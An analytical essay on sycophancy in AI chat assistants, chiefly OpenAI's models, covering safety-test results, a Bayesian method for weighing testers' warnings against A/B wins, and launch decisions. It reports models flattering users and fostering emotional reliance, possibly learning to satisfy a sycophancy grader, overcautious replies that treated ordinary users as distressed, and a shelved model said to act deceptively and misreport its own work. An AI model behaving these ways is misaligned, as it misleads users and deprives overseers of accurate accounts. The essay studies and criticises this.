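These are relative reductions from a model known for flattery, and the card doesn't give the underlying rates. A 69% reduction could be a fall from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of grader produced the test results, GPT-5 may have learned partly to avoid what the grader scored as flattery. Labels from people who had no part in the training would be a good check on this.

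After the October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. The table shows results from several releases. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so the scores don't measure how often problems occur in ordinary use.

| Release | What the test measured | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 main model, August 2025 | Sycophancy in fixed conversations (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 |
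| GPT-5 update, October 2025 | Acceptable replies about emotional reliance (higher is better) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | The same, in a later version of the test | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Acceptable messages in chats with simulated users who show emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 |

The rows are not comparable. The August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 when OpenAI first published the reliance test and 0.688 in the GPT-5.1 addendum a few weeks later. A small drop near the top of the scale can also mean a large proportional rise in unacceptable replies. GPT-5.1 Instant's almost quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5%, which OpenAI called a slight regression. The A/B test also pointed to a decline, but with low statistical confidence.

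The simulated users are a recent improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for that August's update to ChatGPT, explains that the simulated user responds to what the assistant writes, so the test can reveal problems that develop over a long exchange. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in its online tests. How reassuring that is depends on how many users those tests included. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after launch and investigate why the results differed.

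Anthropic includes user wellbeing in its standard safety tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes mixed results across those tests compared with Mythos 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model as broadly comparable to Opus 5 on wellbeing and comparable on mental health in longer conversations. Both cards make these comparisons with an earlier model rather than a fixed standard.

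Both companies have also begun to examine the personal advice their assistants give. Clubic reports that Anthropic found Claude too willing to accept a user's side of a story, and changed its training so that Claude does this less, even when the user pushes for approval. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had worked with mental health experts on a test of how new versions of ChatGPT answer difficult questions about relationships. Such a test would address a gap in the GPT-5.6 card, which has sections on mental health and hallucinations but none on sycophancy.

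## Deciding when the metrics and the expert testers disagree

Before the April 2025 launch, OpenAI's A/B test favored the update, but some expert testers thought the model felt off. OpenAI later described the decision as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". That wording treats the testers' warning as weaker evidence than the A/B test, though a rough impression of the model's behavior can be better evidence of sycophancy than a precise measurement of user engagement or satisfaction.

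### Combining a win and a warning

Bayes' rule puts both on the same scale:

odds afterward = odds before × P(evidence | more sycophantic) / P(evidence | not more sycophantic).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five of a company's candidate models is more sycophantic than the model it would replace. The probability that a new candidate is more sycophantic is then 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If sycophantic candidates win A/B tests exactly as often as others, the likelihood ratio for a win is 1, and the probability stays at 20% after the new candidate wins.

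Next, the testers warn that the candidate gushes. Suppose they give such a warning about 60% of sycophantic candidates and 20% of the others, so the ratio is 3. The odds become

0.25 × 1 × 3 = 0.75,

which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%.

The win doesn't offset the warning, because it was never evidence against sycophancy. It may even be weak evidence for it, since flattering replies earned higher ratings in several experiments. If 60% of sycophantic candidates win their tests and 40% of the others do, the win has a ratio of 1.5, and the probability after both pieces of evidence is 53%. (Multiplying the ratios assumes that testers are no more likely to warn about a sycophantic candidate that wins than about one that loses, and likewise for the others.)

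The answer depends heavily on the starting probability and on how good the testers are.

| Probability before the warning | Warning 1.5 times as likely if sycophantic | 3 times as likely | 10 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 71% |
| 40% | 50% | 67% | 87% |

If a team complains about the tone of nearly every candidate, its complaints warrant the ratio in the left-hand column or a lower one. A specific warning usually warrants a higher ratio than a vague one. "It told me my plan was brilliant and never mentioned the rent" is hard to explain unless the model flatters users, while "it feels off" could be a reaction to a change in punctuation.

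Silence from the testers is also evidence. If they flag the same 60% of sycophantic candidates and 20% of the others, they stay silent about 40% of sycophantic candidates and 80% of the others. Silence therefore halves the odds that a candidate is sycophantic, lowering the probability from 20% to 11%.

Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if the testers reached them separately. Two independent warnings, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the probability to 69%. If the second tester had read the first one's complaint in a shared channel, the probability may be close to 43%, the figure for a single warning. A company can avoid this by collecting written verdicts before the testers talk to each other.

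### Launch, hold, test or limit

Whether 43% is too high depends on what the company stands to gain and lose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good update is worth 10 units to users and a sycophantic one costs them 20. The company has at least four options:

- It can launch to everyone.
- It can hold the update and keep the current model.
- It can launch with limits, such as using the new model for most requests and the old one for personal advice. Suppose this keeps 8 of the 10 units of benefit and cuts the harm from 20 units to 4.
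- It can first run a targeted test, such as the matched prompts in which some users are wrong, and launch only if the model passes. Suppose 90% of good candidates pass and 10% of sycophantic ones do.

| Decision | Value if not more sycophantic (57%) | Value if more sycophantic (43%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to everyone | +10 | −20 | −2.9 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Launch with limits | +8 | −4 | +2.9 |
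| Targeted test first | +9 | −2 | +4.3, minus the cost of delay |

If each week of delay reduces the value of an option by one unit, a one-week test is the best choice, at 3.3. A two-week test would be worth 2.3, less than launching with limits. Delay reduces the value more if the update fixes something urgent, and less if the current model is already good.

A test is worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision. With these values, launching to everyone is better than holding when the probability of sycophancy is below one in three. A pass would lower the probability from 43% to 8%, and a failure would raise it to 87%, so the company should launch to everyone only after a pass. If the testers' evidence were so strong that the probability was already 90%, a pass would lower it only to 50%, and the company should still not launch to everyone. If the probability were 2%, even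 a failure would raise it only to 16%, and the company would still launch to everyone.

Launching with limits depends on recognizing the risky conversations. OpenAI already has ChatGPT send conversations that show signs of acute distress to particular models. But someone who asks for help with a household budget may mention a divorce in the tenth message, and a company that sorts only by the opening request would miss it. Holding back a launch, meanwhile, keeps whatever faults the current model has. Holding back HH, for example, would have left people with GG, which Altman also considered too sycophantic.

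OpenAI's account of April 2025 mentions only two options, launching the update or withholding it. OpenAI had not finished its own sycophancy test, but it could have written a few dozen prompts containing bad business plans within days, and the model's responses could have settled what the testers meant by "off".

### OpenAI's promise and its record

On May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches because of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would, in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an opt-in "alpha" phase before release, and would explain known limitations when announcing small updates.

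OpenAI's commitment on qualitative signals is the hardest to check. To prove it had kept the commitment, the company would need to point to a model that it held back because testers objected to the model's manner, even though users liked it.

The clearest sign that behavior can now stop a launch is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI shelved it even though it had become better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Deception was on the May 2025 list, so the decision fits the promise. But neither report mentions an A/B test or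 a tester's general impression, and the faults concerned work the model did on its own, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a model that flatters people and does well in A/B tests.

GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, is a less favorable case. By then, OpenAI had added mental health and emotional reliance to its pre-launch checks, as it had promised to do with sycophancy. The new model did worse than the October version on both. In difficult conversations about mental health, the share of acceptable replies fell from 94.4% to 88.3%, so the share of unacceptable replies roughly doubled. Live measurements suggested a slight improvement on mental health, but with low confidence. OpenAI launched the model, published the lower scores and said it would keep investigating.

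This doesn't break the promise, because OpenAI never said that every decline would block a launch, and the model still did better than the version from August. However, the company didn't publish the score that would have blocked the launch, so outsiders can see that OpenAI ran the check, but not whether the model came close to failing.

Some problems with conversational style have continued to reach users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on March 16, 2026, that reduced teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…". These phrases resemble the "one more thing" replies that kept people chatting in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. It is unclear from the notes whether testers had noticed the phrases before release. The notes also show that OpenAI can reverse a launch quickly when it has a metric to act on. In June 2025, it withdrew a version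 of o4-mini after less than a week because automated monitoring detected more flagged content.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. It had released the model three weeks earlier. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated model made more factual errors than the earlier October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, although fewer than the August model. Its score on OpenAI's mental health benchmark fell from 51.7 to 48.7. If both scores have the standard error given for the new one, about 0.97 points, the drop is 2.2 times the standard error of the difference and probably not due to chance.

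OpenAI disclosed these declines, which fits its promise about known limitations. But as Infobae notes, citing the specialist site Mixed, it released no comparison of how much each version flatters. The public therefore can't tell how much flattery OpenAI removed. The update also shortened replies by about 12%, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the errors came from reducing the flattery, shortening the replies or something else.

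Independent studies suggest that the models have improved. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes a study in which researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. In research by the nonprofit lab Transluce, GPT-5.6 Sol was less prone to foster unhealthy dependence or support possibly delusional beliefs. Better training could produce these results even if no tester had stopped a launch.

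None of these accounts describes OpenAI holding back a model because testers disliked its manner, even though users preferred it. Such a decision might stay private, since a company doesn't have to announce an update it never shipped. The available evidence therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI kept or broke the promise.

### When the testers are wrong

OpenAI's testers are experienced model designers who rely partly on taste. People who read chatbot replies all day may tire of a cheerful phrase that someone who uses the assistant twice a week enjoys. Colleagues also tend to share tastes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which objected to HH, had helped change ChatGPT's voice from a "prudent robot" to a warm friend. Its members may have judged HH partly against the voice they had worked to create.

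The testers were right about HH, but one correct warning doesn't show how reliable they are. People know about that warning because the launch went badly. If the testers had felt the same unease about four earlier updates that turned out well, nobody would have had a reason to report it. OpenAI's account doesn't say how often its testers warn about a model or how often they turn out to be right, and no developer appears to publish such a record.

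A record based only on launches would take years to build. Suppose testers had judged 20 updates and warned about six of the ten that proved sycophantic and two of the ten that didn't. This would match the ratio of 3 in the example, but a gap at least that large would occur about 17% of the time even if their warnings were unrelated to sycophancy. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. At that rate, 20 updates would take about four years.

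Instead of guessing how accurate its testers are, a company could measure their accuracy directly, which would also be a faster way to learn. It could train several versions of one model to be more or less flattering, mix them with ordinary candidates, and ask testers to judge each without telling them which is which. Forty such trials would take weeks. The results would apply best to the kinds of flattery the company had planted.

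Testers may also soon have fewer written rules to cite. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec, and that the tone should now adapt to each person's preferences. Testers can still object that a reply is dishonest, since honesty is one of the document's five values. But if a reply gushes with praise without saying anything false, their objection will rest more on taste than before.

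Overruling users can be paternalistic as well as mistaken. In early 2026, people complained that ChatGPT treated ordinary questions as signs of panic. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, ChatGPT told them to "take a breath" or assured them they were "not broken". Some felt "infantilized" and canceled their subscriptions. OpenAI changed the tone in March with GPT-5.3 Instant.

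These users knew whether they were panicking, so they could judge that reply better than any tester. A well-meant attempt to protect users can annoy far more people than it helps. For example, if 1% of users were in distress and the assistant recognized all of them but also mistook 5% of the others for distressed, about five of every six people it tried to calm would already be calm.

Users know whether a reply is too long, too cold or condescending, and a company needs a strong reason to overrule them on those points. But they often can't tell whether the assistant's praise was deserved or its account of a quarrel was fair. When a tester warns about those problems, a high approval rate is weak evidence against the warning.

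### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

Releasing a less flattering model can upset a developer's users. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained that it was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Yet outside experts who tested both models considered GPT-5 safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

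OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these customers had wanted more time to move creative work to another model, while others preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The company says their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Customers can now choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "candid", and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm.

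Personality settings are a sensible compromise because they let each user choose the assistant's manner. They are safe only if the assistant points out the same flaws in the friendly setting as in the candid one. A company should therefore run its sycophancy tests on every setting, since a result for the default doesn't cover the others.

OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026, that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Business customers could keep it in their custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Most users could no longer choose GPT-4o, and only 0.1% of all users still did each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates at about 100,000 people. If, say, 5% of users had access, that 0.1% would be 2% of those who could choose it.

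Some of those who remained were deeply attached. They sent thousands of messages to a podcast on which Altman was a guest, and a few tried to recreate the model on their own computers. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some could grieve as they would for a friend, and that isolated people might have used the model to practice social skills. The protests are strong evidence that losing GPT-4o hurt these users, but they don't show whether using it had been good for them, because people can also grieve for a friend who harmed them.

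In October 2025, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. According to four people with access to OpenAI's internal messages, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to the memo that set the goal of 5% more daily users.

In December, Altman told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that he asked for "better use of user signals", which include the one-click ratings that had contributed to the trouble with GPT-4o. They add that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of that approach. Tangermann notes in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that he also wanted the company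 to top LM Arena.

It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI reached the 5% goal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT missed a separate target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. OpenAI dismissed that report as "prime clickbait", according to The Next Web.

These memos are good evidence about incentives. Managers who have to increase daily use will find it harder to reject a model that does, and the testers who object to it will be arguing against a company goal. In the Bayes example, an outsider might reasonably raise the starting probability of sycophancy from 20% to 40%, and the same warning would then bring it to 67% instead of 43%.

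The memos are poor evidence about any particular model. GPT-5.1 Instant came out weeks after the Code Orange and scored worse on emotional reliance, but the timing doesn't show that the Code Orange caused the worse score. OpenAI could also have pursued the 5% goal with faster replies or fewer mistakes. Some commercial pressure also discourages flattery. OpenAI faces at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, and Arizona's attorney general sued in October 2026, alleging that the company made ChatGPT flattering to keep people using it. The courts haven't ruled on that allegation, but the cost of defending such claims gives OpenAI a reason to avoid them. Only tests of a particular model can show which pressure influenced it more.

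### What to ask a developer that cites user approval

In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem in two of its settings because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". People can feel a shorter wait at once, but they may never notice that an answer has become less accurate. OpenAI says it runs experiments to balance speed against quality, but the release note gives no results. An outside reader who meets a claim of this kind can ask:

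1. **How large was the preference, and what was the comparison?** "Users preferred it" could mean 50.2% or 70%, and the older model may have been sycophantic too.

2. **Could the people who approved have noticed the fault?** If the company cites approval of advice, it should also report how often the assistant corrected users who were wrong.

3. **Did the same kind of feedback train the model?** If so, the approval rate is partly a measure of how well the training worked.

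4. **What did the testers say before launch, and who decided to go ahead?** The testers' own words are more useful than a summary that reduces "it praises everything" to a concern about tone.

5. **What result would have stopped the launch?** A developer that set a limit in advance can name it. One that can't may have decided what counted as acceptable after seeing the score.

6. **How often have testers' objections changed a decision, and how often were they right?** A company that always overrules its testers gains little from asking them. One that never does is relying on tastes it may not have checked.

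7. **Did the company release the version it tested?** The system prompt, memory and personality settings should match too.

A developer may have good reasons to withhold private conversations or details that would help a competitor, but it can answer most of these questions with a few percentages and dates. If it publishes only the approval rate, a reader should treat the figure as evidence that people liked the assistant and should not change their estimate of the assistant's honesty.
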